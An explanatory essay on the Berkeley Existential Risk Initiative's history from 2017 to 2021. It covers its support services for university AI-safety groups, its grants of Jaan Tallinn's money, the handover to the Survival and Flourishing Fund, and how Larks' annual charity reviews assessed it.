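# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative from 2017 to 2021, as assessed in Larks' annual charity reviews

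## What BERI does and how Larks reviewed charities

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that provides free services to university research groups working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry, Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020. BERI hires people, buys equipment and organises events for researchers whose universities cannot easily do these things. It does little research of its own.

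Larks is the pseudonym of a donor with a background in institutional investment. Every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks reviewed the research and finances of organisations working on AI safety to help other donors decide where to give. The reviews appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about existential risk. The 2017 review had no entry for BERI, and Larks removed the 2018 entry at BERI's request. The 2020 and 2021 reviews described BERI favourably as a way to fund university research.

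### Why a university group might need BERI

A research group can have money and still be unable to spend it on what it needs, or to spend it soon enough. The following case is hypothetical.

Suppose a professor has a grant and wants to hire a software engineer for three months to turn an algorithm from a paper into code that other people can run. To hire through the university, the professor drafts a job description, the personnel office assigns the post a grade, and the grants office checks whether the funder's terms allow it. The department then advertises, interviews and makes an offer on the university's pay scale. The first candidate takes a job at a company instead, so the department starts again, and the engineer arrives after five months. In the meantime, a doctoral student may have written the code instead, putting off a thesis chapter to do it.

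The same professor can instead email BERI, which considers whether the task is worth doing, finds a contractor and signs the contract in its own name. The contractor works alongside the group while BERI handles the pay, and after a short trial both sides decide whether to continue. Because the money comes from donations to BERI and never goes to the university, the university's hiring rules do not apply.

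In its first grant proposal, BERI (2017) presented its small size as an advantage because it could "try before we buy", typically giving a new contractor two months on a minor project before offering anything larger. It expected to try several people for some roles. Its executive director would assess the impact of each request and whether somebody else would do the job anyway.

Open Philanthropy saw the same problem and supported BERI in its first year. It is a large grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy explained its support by citing its impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. It offered no figures for this.

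Most of BERI's help in these years went to three groups:

- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, does machine-learning research on safety, especially on how a system can infer what people want from how they behave.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge works on a range of existential risks, AI among them, and mostly writes about strategy.
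- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, covered a similar range and also did technical work on AI.

CHAI was the first group BERI helped, and its early requests were modest. It arranged its first workshop at short notice and needed help outside office hours, when Berkeley's own staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student, had been responsible for CHAI's website until a web developer on contract to BERI took it over. The developer usually made changes the day they were requested. BERI also argued that young academics advance by publishing papers, so maintaining a software package does little for their careers, whereas an engineer who wants a job in industry can point to a working package as an accomplishment.

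BERI's list of services had grown by 2022. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, which Bernath posted on the EA Forum as "sawyer" (2022), gives examples that include hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice, paying contractors abroad, and buying from a supplier that the university does not support. Bernath claimed that this help also improves morale, since researchers care about the projects that get stuck. Bernath also doubted that existential risk research meets more bureaucracy than other subjects do. If so, these obstacles are common across universities, and BERI specialises in existential risk more because of its mission than because the field has unusual needs. Peter Wildeford replied that other causes might also lack an equivalent because, within effective altruism, the movement to which most of these donors belong, far more of the work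 on the long-term future takes place at universities.

BERI's support could extend to a full-time technical hire. In November 2021 sawyer advertised for a machine-learning engineer to work full-time with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, writing a software library for "Seldonian" algorithms, which are learning algorithms with built-in safety constraints. BERI would employ the engineer. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled fund whose appointed managers choose grants on behalf of individual donors, had paid for at least a year of the work. This arrangement was typical. BERI said in a later job advertisement that, apart from the core staff who run the charity, its employees and contractors work within the groups they support.

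The best evidence on whether BERI's help changes what gets done comes from BERI itself. In January 2022, it sent an anonymous survey to 58 people across its 14 university collaborations and received 28 responses. By the respondents' estimates, 35% of the projects that BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of the respondents' own time. BERI made little difference to the remaining tenth or so. These are generous estimates from people who receive a free service, half of those invited did not reply, and the averages treat every respondent as having had the same number of projects. Even if the true figures are much lower, the results suggest that BERI's help made a difference. The survey did not measure whether the projects were any good, which Larks wanted to know about every organisation.

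### How Larks judged a charity

Larks likened the reviews to GiveWell's work on global health charities and to a securities analyst's work for investors. The basic method was to compare what an organisation had produced over the year with its budget, which gave a rough sense of its average cost-effectiveness. Donors would ideally know what the next dollar would buy, but the average is a guide to that only if the organisation can keep spending about as well as it has so far. The 2021 review covered December 2020 to the end of November 2021, because the reviews came out in December and would otherwise have missed a month's papers.

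Larks measured output mainly by papers, and gave two reasons for putting them ahead of outreach. First, papers are much easier to measure. Interest in AI safety had grown a great deal, but nobody could tell whose outreach deserved the credit. Second, Larks believed that progress depends on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work does this better than popular or political campaigning. A reader who thinks governments will have to act first has reason to trust the rankings less.

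Larks relied mostly on public information. Larks read the papers, emailed organisations a few simple questions and showed them drafts of their entries, BERI included. Larks thought this approach less prone to bias than relying on inside information, which tends to favour people the reviewer already knows, and readers could check most of the information. Its weakness, Larks admitted, was that many relevant facts never became public.

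Larks disagreed with other funders about how to choose charities. Larks thought many of them looked for a brilliant individual who "gets it" and backed that person. Larks saw some merit in this but put more weight on results, partly out of habit as an investor and partly out of concern that the other approach would overfund skilled talkers and the funder's own friends. As a concession, Larks began asking organisations who had joined and who had left, and found them much more willing to mention the people who had joined.

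### Reserves and runway

Money in the bank told Larks how urgently an organisation needed more. The measure was runway, the number of years for which existing funds would last. In the 2020 and 2021 reviews the formula was:

runway = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ next year's budget

The 2018 review had used a different denominator:

runway = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

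The change affects comparisons between years. A hypothetical charity with $1.2 million in cash and grants, a $1 million budget for the coming year, and $400,000 of annual funding already committed by a donor would have 1.2 years of runway under the later formula. Under the 2018 formula it would have 2 years, because the $1.2 million only has to cover the remaining $600,000 a year. Larks called all such figures "suggestive only", since organisations differed in how much they disclosed and the seemingly simple calculation ran into many problems with the data.

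In 2018 Larks was reluctant to accept that a charity needed more money if it wanted more than a year of runway. By 2020 the limit had moved to around 18 months. Larks granted that a charity is expensive to close and restart, and that it should not have to shut because of a donor's whim. But money held in reserve could fund work now, at the same charity or another one, and a charity with large reserves has less need to convince donors that its work is useful. A charity with a year's funds in December would also have whatever it raised that month.

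The 2018 review extended the argument to a case in which donors think a charity should hold smaller reserves than the charity wants. The charity cuts its activities to make its money last longer. Donors then conclude that its smaller budget requires a smaller reserve, so it cuts again. Eventually the cautious charity would have nothing, and its funding would go to groups that turn donations into work more quickly, an outcome Larks was content with.

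BERI argued in 2017 that it needed at least a year and a half of secure funding, because it depended on people and could not recruit contractors without guaranteeing them at least a year of work. That was more than Larks would readily have endorsed in 2018, but about what Larks later accepted.

### What the method meant for BERI

Larks' approach deliberately favoured older organisations. Because a new organisation's value all lies in the future, Larks thought its money should come mostly from people who know it well. As its track record grows, more distant donors can take over, much as a start-up moves from early backers to the stock market. BERI was at the first stage in 2017. Critch had incorporated it that February, and BERI conceded that it did "not yet have a robust track record".

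That problem would fade as BERI got older, but the emphasis on papers was a more lasting difficulty, because a support charity's work ends up in other people's publications. If BERI's engineer saves a CHAI researcher a month, the resulting paper counts for CHAI, and a reviewer who divides papers by budget will find that BERI has spent money and published almost nothing. There were occasional exceptions, such as a long research agenda by Critch and David Krueger, which Larks covered under CHAI in 2020, noting BERI among the affiliations. Larks could not easily have used a different measure. BERI planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked and how satisfied researchers were, but to share these records only confidentially with funders. A large funder could ask to see them, but a reviewer working mostly from public sources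 had to judge BERI by the groups it chose to help.

Larks had a mild preference for projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which the reviews described as very expensive and as politically and socially dysfunctional. Larks also thought that many funders paid too little attention to projects elsewhere. One reader objected that such general complaints prove little and that comparing similar organisations in the Bay Area and England would be better, which seems right. The preference gave reasons both for and against BERI. The charity had Berkeley in its name and CHAI as its first client, but by 2020 it was also supporting groups at Oxford and Cambridge, and in 2021 Larks described it as "formerly Berkeley-based".

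### Disclosures and the coded conclusions

Larks knew many of the people under review. In 2018 Larks disclosed having applied for a job at FHI and having held a summer fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, when it had an earlier name. Larks also disclosed having friends at about a dozen organisations, including BERI, CHAI, CSER and FHI. Larks reported no financial ties beyond being a donor, and advised readers worried about bias to give more weight to the organisations where Larks had no friends. In 2020 Larks added that a family member had done contract work for Open Philanthropy.

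The 2021 warning was much broader. Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest and could not disclose them all individually because of another ethical constraint, so Larks advised readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. This warning is honest but hard to use, because it doesn't indicate which entries to discount or in which direction. Larks also asked readers not to treat that year's donation decision as a recommendation.

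Larks wrote the final paragraphs of each review, which contained the decisions, in rot13 so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. Rot13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, so "BERI" becomes "OREV". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying rot13 again restores the text, and readers could decode the decisions in seconds.

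## 2017 and 2018: BERI's first funding and a review removed at its request

### The Long-Term Future Fund's first grant

The LTFF opened to donors in February 2017, the same month that Critch incorporated BERI. Critch asked the fund's manager, Nick Beckstead, for $50,000. On 21 March Beckstead granted BERI the fund's entire balance, $14,838.02. According to EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), Beckstead's account of the grant, the rest of the $50,000 came from a group of donors called the EA Giving Group and from a personal donor-advised fund, an account in which a donor sets money aside for later gifts.

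Beckstead made the grant because he thought researchers could use faster and more flexible support than a university can give, and he knew Critch and believed Critch could provide it. The grant also seemed competitive with the alternatives, and he expected to get a sense within a year or two of how helpful BERI had been. He did not estimate what BERI would achieve, and it had little track record because it was only a month old.

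Beckstead admitted that he "did not check much" whether another donor could or would have paid instead. He saw himself as a natural first funder for projects like this, and he trusted BERI's other potential donors to give their money fairly wisely. The argument seems to be that if another donor would have given BERI the $14,838, Beckstead's grant freed that donor to give the same sum elsewhere, and a wise donor would use it well. This seems reasonable for such a small grant, because a proper check would have taken too much time for the sum involved, but it would be a weak excuse for a grant of several hundred thousand dollars.

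Larks wanted new organisations to be funded by people who knew them well, and this grant came from such a person. But Beckstead was also backing someone he knew based on an idea, and Larks thought other funders did this too often.

### BERI's plan and Open Philanthropy's grant

BERI's next big funder, Open Philanthropy, was not wholly independent of the first, since Beckstead also worked there. His colleague Daniel Dewey investigated the $403,890 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in July 2017. The grant equaled BERI's main request, which was $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI, each for a year and a half. It did not cover the additional $245,810 that BERI had said it could use for a "stretch" goal.

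When it applied, BERI had a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. It counted about $50,000 as available, including a $5,000 loan due that year. Its plan would cost roughly $269,000 a year, so without the loan it had about two months of runway by the formula that Larks later adopted. The grant raised this to about 20 months. The two-month figure makes BERI's position look somewhat worse than it was, since BERI would not have made all the planned hires without the money.

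Critch was a full-time AI safety researcher and wanted to spend at most one day a week managing BERI. The core budget would therefore pay for a part-time operations manager, a writer on contract, and a part-time deputy director who might eventually replace him.

BERI listed the roles for CHAI roughly in order of priority, starting with a machine-learning engineer. The engineer would release CHAI's software for others to use, reproduce published results in a form CHAI could build on, turn theoretical algorithms into working programs and measure which ones worked best. Some of the work would go into software for an AI virtual assistant, from which CHAI hoped to learn more about controlling advanced AI systems and aligning them with human values. The list continued with a generalist for odd jobs such as researching design firms, an event coordinator, a typesetter for papers, a Python programmer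 and an illustrator. BERI intended to move money freely between these roles as CHAI's needs changed.

The stretch funding would mostly have bought more hours from the same contractors, for CHAI or for other researchers. BERI hoped eventually to offer almost anything a company might provide to make its staff more productive, including office snacks, help with travel, ergonomic desks, grants for visiting researchers, and courses in mathematics and computer science. Core operations would have taken 25% of this larger budget, compared with 40% of the budget Open Philanthropy funded, which is an argument for the bigger grant. But BERI had so far helped only one group, with a workshop and a website, which is an argument against it. FHI was interested, and a few small projects with it were in development, but none were finished.

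BERI promised few results because it was very young and much of its work would be responding to needs that nobody could foresee. It did expect its collaborators to feel satisfied and supported, and considered this a useful proxy for success "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators". That condition is important because a researcher's satisfaction is some evidence that the help was useful to them, but whether it reduced existential risk depends on the research. Somebody who thought little of CHAI's work would have had no reason to fund BERI in 2017.

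Open Philanthropy had helped to launch CHAI and already thought well of it, so it valued BERI insofar as BERI could provide CHAI with these services. It also thought it "plausible" that BERI could later do the same for other academic institutions.

### BERI's absence from the 2017 review

Larks' December 2017 review covered six organisations at some length and a few others briefly, but did not include BERI. Larks gave no reason. It may have been that BERI was only ten months old and published no research of its own, or that Larks had been busy with a day job and had much less time for the review than the year before. The review did include a paper by Critch on how an AI system should serve two people with different beliefs, under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

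The review may also refer indirectly to BERI's grant. In a list of the year's developments, Larks wrote that the LTFF had made "one smallish grant related to AI Safety" and had kept the other 96% of its money. Larks did not name the recipient, but it was very probably BERI. The fund's only grant by mid-December 2017 went to BERI, which at the time was supporting only people who worked on AI safety. The percentage fits too. Henry Stanley's January 2018 EA Forum post, *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, gives the fund's unallocated balance as $348,167. If that and the $14,838 grant were all the money the fund had ever received, it had kept just under 96%.

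The delay had a lot to do with Beckstead's job at Open Philanthropy. He later explained that most of the grants he wanted to make could go through Open Philanthropy, which had more money, so he had concentrated on those. BERI likewise received a small first grant from the LTFF and, four months later, a much larger one from Open Philanthropy. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) shows that the LTFF's next payout, in August 2018, gave about $917,000 to four better-established organisations, including MIRI, and nothing to BERI.

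BERI's absence mattered most to readers who wanted to help CHAI. Larks thought CHAI's research was good and its team promising, but did not donate because CHAI was understood to have enough money for the time being. BERI existed to help groups that had money but could not easily spend it, so donating to BERI was another way to help CHAI that some donors might have wanted to consider. However, BERI hardly needed their donations that winter because it had a grant from Open Philanthropy.

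Larks also encouraged CHAI to keep its website more up to date. BERI's web developer had been looking after the site earlier in the year, but only until CHAI could hire its own, and may have left by December. If not, the most likely explanation for the outdated site is that nobody was asking the developer for updates.

### The entry that Larks removed

BERI's position had changed considerably by the next review. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that in December 2017 the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's new programme of grants to other organisations, and that BERI also received two unrestricted donations of $100,000. By July 2018, Beckstead hoped BERI would fund the kind of new projects he didn't have time for himself.

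Larks' December 2018 review included an entry on BERI, which BERI asked Larks to take down after publication. Larks replaced it with a three-sentence note explaining that BERI had made the request, that Larks was "reluctantly complying" as a professional courtesy, and that Larks would "rescind any suggestion that BERI may be a good place to donate". Larks also apologized to readers for the inconvenience.

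Larks did not give BERI's reason, and BERI does not appear to have published one. The EA Forum's entry on BERI lists only one post about the charity from that month, in which Critch asked for information about three organisations that BERI might fund. Larks' wording does not make clear whether the deleted text recommended BERI or was only something that some readers might have taken for a recommendation. The paragraphs in which Larks announced that year's donations do not now mention BERI.

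Larks had shown BERI a draft, so BERI could have objected earlier. It is unknown whether BERI raised concerns then, or whether somebody else there read the entry only once it was public.

### What such requests cost donors

FHI had made a similar request a year before, with milder consequences. It asked to be left out of the 2017 review, and Larks agreed not to comment on whether it was a good place to donate. Larks still wrote that FHI would have been "a strong candidate", depending on its finances, and called its list of publications impressive. Larks also praised two of its papers, one of them for stating openly that its method of training AI systems safely would not scale. The 2018 review included FHI again.

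Donors interested in FHI therefore still had most of the evidence without a verdict, because FHI's papers were public. BERI had few papers of its own, and only funders could see its records, so an outsider's description of BERI was more useful to a small donor than one of FHI would have been. Most of the other published assessments came from people closer to BERI. Beckstead knew Critch, and BERI's staff had reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about the 2017 grant before it was published. Larks also had friends at BERI, but was writing for other donors.

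Removals can also distort the rest of a review. If a reviewer writes ten entries, six of them favourable, and deletes two of the four critical ones at the charities' request, readers see six favourable entries out of eight, and charities in general look better than the reviewer thinks they are. A visible note like the one Larks left reduces this distortion because readers know that something is missing. They may also assume the worst about the charity, but in BERI's case they would have little basis for it, since Larks' note implies that any suggestion the entry made about donating was favourable.

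A charity can have respectable reasons for wanting to be left out of a review, though no evidence connects any of these to BERI. The entry might contain mistakes or reveal something a partner had shared in confidence. The charity might not be seeking public donations and might not want to spend staff time answering questions from readers who think it is. A support charity might also think that a review of its papers is a poor way to judge its work.

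Most of these problems can be fixed without removing the review. A reviewer can correct a mistake, cut a confidential sentence or print the charity's objection next to the verdict. Larks had already dealt with a charity that didn't want money in 2017, by noting that CHAI was not looking for more funding and then briefly surveying its work. A similar entry on BERI would have given donors more information than the note did. Larks did not have to let charities veto assessments of their public work, and on the available evidence, complying with BERI's request looks like a mistake. It is an understandable one, because a reviewer who depends on charities to answer emails and share their budgets every year has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

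Larks also took secrecy seriously when reviewing MIRI in 2018, after it announced in November that it would keep most of its results private by default. Larks accepted that some research might be too dangerous to publish, but argued that giving people money merely because they say they are doing good work invites abuse. Larks stopped donating to MIRI after many years of doing so. As one solution, Larks considered having large donors see the private work and vouch for it to everybody else.

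BERI's funders could have done something similar with its confidential records, and its largest early institutional funder did give again. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019), published by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, records a further $250,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019, the month after the review. The money was for machine-learning engineers, the role at the top of BERI's list in 2017. The second grant suggests that Open Philanthropy was content with the first. But Open Philanthropy said it recommended the grant because, after talking to various professors and students, it believed CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Small donors could learn more from this about CHAI's needs than about how well BERI had met them.

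## 2019: BERI stops making grants and concentrates on university groups

### Giving away Tallinn's money

In its first two years BERI also gave cash to other organisations. It announced the grants programme in September 2017 with $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that funds research and campaigns on existential risk. Tallinn's gift of about $5 million that December made the programme much bigger than the rest of BERI. It was roughly twelve times as much as Open Philanthropy had given that summer for BERI's staff and its work with CHAI.

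Timelines Wiki lists the programme's grants up to March 2018, which add up to $1,375,000:

| Recipient | Total | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $1,000,000 | $800,000 towards a permanent venue, $100,000 for LessWrong 2.0, $100,000 with no purpose listed |
| MIRI | $200,000 | None listed; half came during MIRI's year-end fundraiser |
| FLI | $150,000 | None listed |
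| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $25,000 | A conference and a symposium on AI, ethics and society |

CFAR runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and LessWrong 2.0 was a rebuilt version of the site where Larks published.

The later grants also went mostly to established organisations. Larks counted $1,615,933 in grants between December 2018 and November 2019, of which $600,000 went to MIRI. Intellispect, a website that compiles charities' tax filings, lists 18 grants since 2018 totalling $5,923,837, an average of about $330,000.

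It is only partly clear how BERI chose the recipients. Larks described the programme as helping Tallinn allocate money, and BERI called Critch "instrumental" in making the grants. Critch sometimes asked the public for information, as in the December 2018 post about three organisations. In January 2018 BERI set up a second legal entity, the BERI Support Fund, to provide more oversight of the grants, though according to Timelines Wiki it is unclear how it would do so.

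Critch knew the main recipients well. He had cofounded CFAR and been a research fellow at MIRI, according to the website of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which later took over the grantmaking. These two organisations received 87% of the money in the table. In April 2018 CFAR's Anna Salamon joined BERI as a volunteer to manage a new initiative for people working on existential risk in the Bay Area. Larks worried about this kind of giving, but these ties don't mean the grants were bad, since in such a small field the people who know most about an organisation have often worked there.

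### How a grant differs from a service

The same $100,000 from a donor could pay for quite different things depending on whether BERI used it for a grant or for services. If BERI gave the money to a charity, BERI and its donor would choose the charity, and the charity's managers would decide what to buy. If BERI spent it on services for CHAI, a researcher would ask for something specific, such as an engineer for six months, and BERI would decide whether to pay for it.

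The risks differ too. Once BERI has given away the $100,000, it can do little about a bad purchase except refuse to give again. If it hires an engineer, it can end the arrangement after a short trial and keep most of the money, but it takes on the duties of an employer. If it then raises less than it hoped, it may have to dismiss people, whereas a grantmaker could make fewer grants the next year. A support charity therefore has good reason to want larger reserves than a grantmaker, which makes BERI's 2017 request for a year and a half of secure funding easier to understand.

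A donor to the grants programme was mainly paying for BERI's judgement of other charities. That judgement could be worth a lot to Tallinn, who had millions of dollars to give away, but much less to somebody with $1,000 who already liked MIRI and could donate to it directly. Larks made a similar complaint about the LTFF in 2019. More than a quarter of the money its managers had recommended that year was for major organisations, which Larks thought many donors could assess for themselves. Larks called these grants a mild "tax" on people who gave to the fund to support smaller projects. The complaint would apply at least as strongly to BERI's grants, which went mainly to large organisations.

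Donors to the support work paid for BERI's ability to hire people and get things done. An individual donor cannot easily employ an engineer and place them in a Berkeley laboratory. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had paid for this ability as well as for the contractors themselves.

Combining grantmaking and support work in one charity made BERI harder to assess. A reviewer who compared BERI's total spending with its output would count money it had passed on to MIRI, which would make BERI look expensive. A donor might also admire the support work but think little of the grants, or the reverse.

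### The handover to SFF

BERI announced in the summer of 2019 that it would stop making grants to US charities from Tallinn's donations. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, posted the announcement on the EA Forum on 27 August. BERI said other teams or processes, "separate from BERI", would take over the work, and that Critch would oversee the change and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. The passage gives no reason for the decision.

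BERI would still make grants to individuals in connection with its collaborations. It had also run a competition for individual grants in autumn 2018, with money from Tallinn, and had not decided whether to seek funding for another.

Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support. BERI's grants programme provided SFF's first money, about $2 million that Tallinn had donated to BERI. SFF held it in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Larks' total of $1,615,933 for BERI's grants that year must exclude the transfer, which was larger than that.

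SFF's first round of grants, in the third quarter of 2019, gave $880,000 to six recipients:

- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, received $280,000.
- LessWrong received $260,000.
- FLI received $130,000.
- CFAR received $110,000.
- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received $60,000.
- CSER received $40,000.

More than half of this money went to LessWrong, FLI and CFAR, all of which BERI had funded before.

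The second round was open to applications. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, was also helping to allocate SFF's money. He announced the round on 9 September in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (Habryka 2019) and expected it to distribute between $1 million and $2 million. Individuals could apply only if an established charity sponsored them.

SFF now lists 14 recipients in this round, with grants totaling $920,000. The largest grant, $160,000, went to the Longevity Research Institute. In December 2019, Larks reported 28 recipients and a $300,000 grant to the institute. The difference may come from grants that other donors made on SFF's recommendation, but this is a guess. By SFF's figures, grants from the two rounds totaled $1.8 million, about nine-tenths of the money BERI had provided.

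The new fund was less separate from BERI than the announcement had suggested. In both 2019 and 2020, Larks described SFF as advised by the people on BERI's board, and did not describe it as having a separate team until the 2021 review. Grant selection changed sooner, because SFF used a procedure that combined the views of many evaluators. This probably made the results less dependent on Critch's judgement, although he helped to develop the procedure.

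### Larks' 2019 review

Larks' December 2019 review included BERI again, and unlike the previous year's entry, this one was not removed. Larks had shown BERI a draft, as before.

The entry described BERI as an independent organisation in Berkeley that Critch had founded and still led. It named FHI, CSER and CHAI as groups BERI supported, and summarised the grants programme and the handover to SFF.

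Larks also noted that BERI had supported several of the papers in that year's review. Larks may have missed others, because authors usually name their own institution on a paper's first page but tended not to mention BERI's help there.

BERI had told Larks that it was not seeking public support, but Larks gave a link for anybody who wanted to donate anyway. Larks reported past spending, the next year's budget and the runway for many other charities, but not for BERI.

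Larks also did not say how well BERI had done its work, and the coded conclusions do not mention BERI. This is unsurprising, since donors have little reason to evaluate a charity that does not want donations, but the entry was therefore of little use to anyone trying to decide how good BERI was.

The conclusions assess each of the three groups that BERI supported. Larks planned to donate to CHAI again but noted that its large cash reserves made this less urgent. Larks thought FHI had consistently produced some of the best research but doubted that it needed much more money. Larks thought CSER's research was not focused enough to justify donations for work on AI risk.

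These opinions suggest that a donor might have helped FHI more by giving to BERI than by giving to FHI directly, because Larks thought that FHI, like CHAI in 2017, had good research and enough cash. The argument is weaker for CSER, because better support would not make its research more relevant to AI. Larks did not make this argument in 2019, and BERI was not asking for the money.

Larks declined to evaluate SFF or Open Philanthropy that year because of conflicts of interest with both. Larks declared no such conflict with BERI, even though the same people were advising SFF. The BERI entry made no recommendation, so a conflict would have had little effect on it.

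### A new director and new collaborations

Critch soon handed over leadership of BERI as well. According to the EA Forum's entry on BERI, which cites Critch's February 2020 post "Board and Staff Changes", Sawyer Bernath began leading the organization in 2020. Critch kept a role at BERI and is now its volunteer president. BERI's first grant proposal had already allowed for a successor.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund the support work throughout these changes. After its January 2019 grant for machine-learning engineers, it recommended $705,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI. This grant covered one year of support for machine-learning researchers BERI had hired and two years of support for CHAI. It was much larger than Open Philanthropy's first grant, which suggests growing confidence in the arrangement, although Open Philanthropy published no assessment of what the earlier engineers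 had achieved.

A smaller grant did more to help BERI grow beyond CHAI. Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 had only thought such growth plausible, now recommended $150,000 in general support to help BERI establish new collaborations. This is probably the January 2020 support that Open Philanthropy mentioned in 2022, when it recommended another $100,000 for general support.

BERI still had to judge other organisations when looking for new collaborations. An engineer BERI pays to work with one group cannot work with another at the same time, so offering free help involves some of the same choices as offering grants. However, BERI could begin with a small trial.

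BERI's published records are better for the years after the change. Its *Transparency* page lists annual reports only from 2020 onwards, and audited accounts for 2017 and for each year from 2020 to 2023. The 2019 accounts received only a review, a lighter check than an audit. The page lists no audited or reviewed accounts for 2018, the first full year after Tallinn's $5 million gift. BERI's public tax filings contain detailed financial information, but less about why BERI chose particular recipients or what the grants achieved.

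Tallinn began giving to BERI through SFF, which BERI had helped to start. According to SFF's list, he gave $20,000 for BERI's collaboration with CSER in the first half of 2020 and another $247,000 to BERI in the second half. If BERI's board members were still advising SFF, as Larks wrote that year, this was an obvious conflict of interest. The conflict matters less than it would in an ordinary fund because SFF drew on a wider group of evaluators and the money was Tallinn's own. He had been giving to BERI since 2017, so he already knew of it.

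In December, CHAI (2020) announced the larger gift in *CHAI and BERI Receive Donations* and said that the $247,000 was for BERI's collaboration with CHAI. SFF had also given CHAI $799,000 in cash through the university's foundation (SFF's own list has $779,000). SFF therefore supported CHAI both directly and through BERI, giving about three times as much to the university as to BERI.

Smaller donors were also giving to BERI by then. On Giving Tuesday, 1 December 2020, it received more than $46,000, a year after telling Larks that it was not seeking public donations.

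## 2020 and 2021: Larks' case for funding university research through BERI

By December 2020 BERI was asking the public for money, and Larks made a case for giving it some. The case took up three sentences of the review, which Larks repeated almost unchanged in 2021. It can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The field needs a connection to mainstream academia, and university groups provide it.
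2. These groups risk being inefficient, because they depend on the central university and because their academics are relatively independent.
3. BERI offers donors a targeted way to support them.
4. BERI is therefore potentially an attractive charity to fund.

The first premise follows from Larks' belief that progress depends on persuading AI researchers. Larks thought CHAI engaged with academia better than many other organisations, especially with the latest machine-learning research outside safety. In both years, however, Larks wrote that more and more of the best work was happening at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Donors could do little for these companies, so university groups mattered partly because they were well connected and a donation might still help them.

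The second premise contains two problems, and BERI is designed to address only one of them. BERI can hire a contractor if the university is slow to do so, but it has no remedy if a professor prefers to work on something unrelated to existential risk. Larks noted that some of CHAI's research was unrelated.

Larks gave another example in 2021, an FHI paper on learning safely by imitation. A blog post about the paper explained that it concerned "mesa-optimisers", systems that emerge inside a trained model and pursue goals of their own. The paper itself never used the term, perhaps because of its reviewers, and leaving it out made the paper's significance much harder to understand. Larks thought the paper excellent but called it a good example of the problems of academic research, though faster hiring would not have prevented the omission.

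### Two difficulties at Oxford

In 2018 Larks mentioned an Oxford rule that contracts must be funded in full in advance. The Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy and economics institute at Oxford, later told Larks that "runway" meant little there because it had to fund every employee for several years.

Suppose a group at Oxford wants to hire a researcher for three years at £60,000 a year. Under this rule it needs £180,000 before it can make an offer, so a donor's £100,000 sits in the bank until the rest arrives. This is the sort of inefficiency Larks had in mind, and BERI does help with it. BERI could use the £100,000 to pay a contractor for a year and look for more money in the meantime. However, the contractor would have less security than an Oxford employee and no Oxford post, which may put off good candidates.

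The other, more serious difficulty was that in 2021 the university had temporarily banned FHI from fundraising, and FHI said it could not share its finances as a result. Larks did not know why FHI had been banned and complained that the lack of disclosure made it very hard to assess as a place to donate. FHI apparently had enough money to last until it could start fundraising again, which it expected to do in the new year.

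A donor could still have got around the ban by giving to BERI and restricting the gift to FHI, but this would have helped only in a limited way. Larks also mentioned a hiring freeze at FHI, and BERI could pay for an assistant or an engineer but could not appoint a research fellow at Oxford. The donor would also have been supporting a group whose finances and dispute with its university were hidden.

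Others had noticed these problems. The EA Meta Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, supported the Future of Humanity Foundation, which provided infrastructure for FHI and which Larks thought resembled BERI. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had been part of FHI, left Oxford in 2021, partly to gain operational independence, and Larks thought it might lose some prestige by leaving. BERI lets a group keep its university's prestige while avoiding some of the rules, which is a sensible compromise as long as the university tolerates the group.

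### BERI judges groups, not requests

By 2021 Larks had concluded that BERI was unlikely to refuse a request from a group it supported unless the request was "literally illegal or similar". BERI used its judgement when choosing which groups to support, so Larks advised donors who disliked those groups to give elsewhere.

This was looser than BERI's 2017 plan, under which its executive director would assess the impact of each request. The looser approach makes sense for small purchases, because examining every software subscription would recreate the bureaucracy BERI exists to avoid. The case for it is weaker for a full-time engineer, who costs enough to justify some checking.

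The approach also undermines Larks' 2020 conclusion that BERI could keep "a focus on the mission that might be lost with direct grants". If BERI approves nearly everything, the focus has to come from the researchers, as it would with a direct grant. BERI can still end a trial, and its money can't be absorbed into a department's general budget, but its advantage over direct grants is smaller than Larks suggested.

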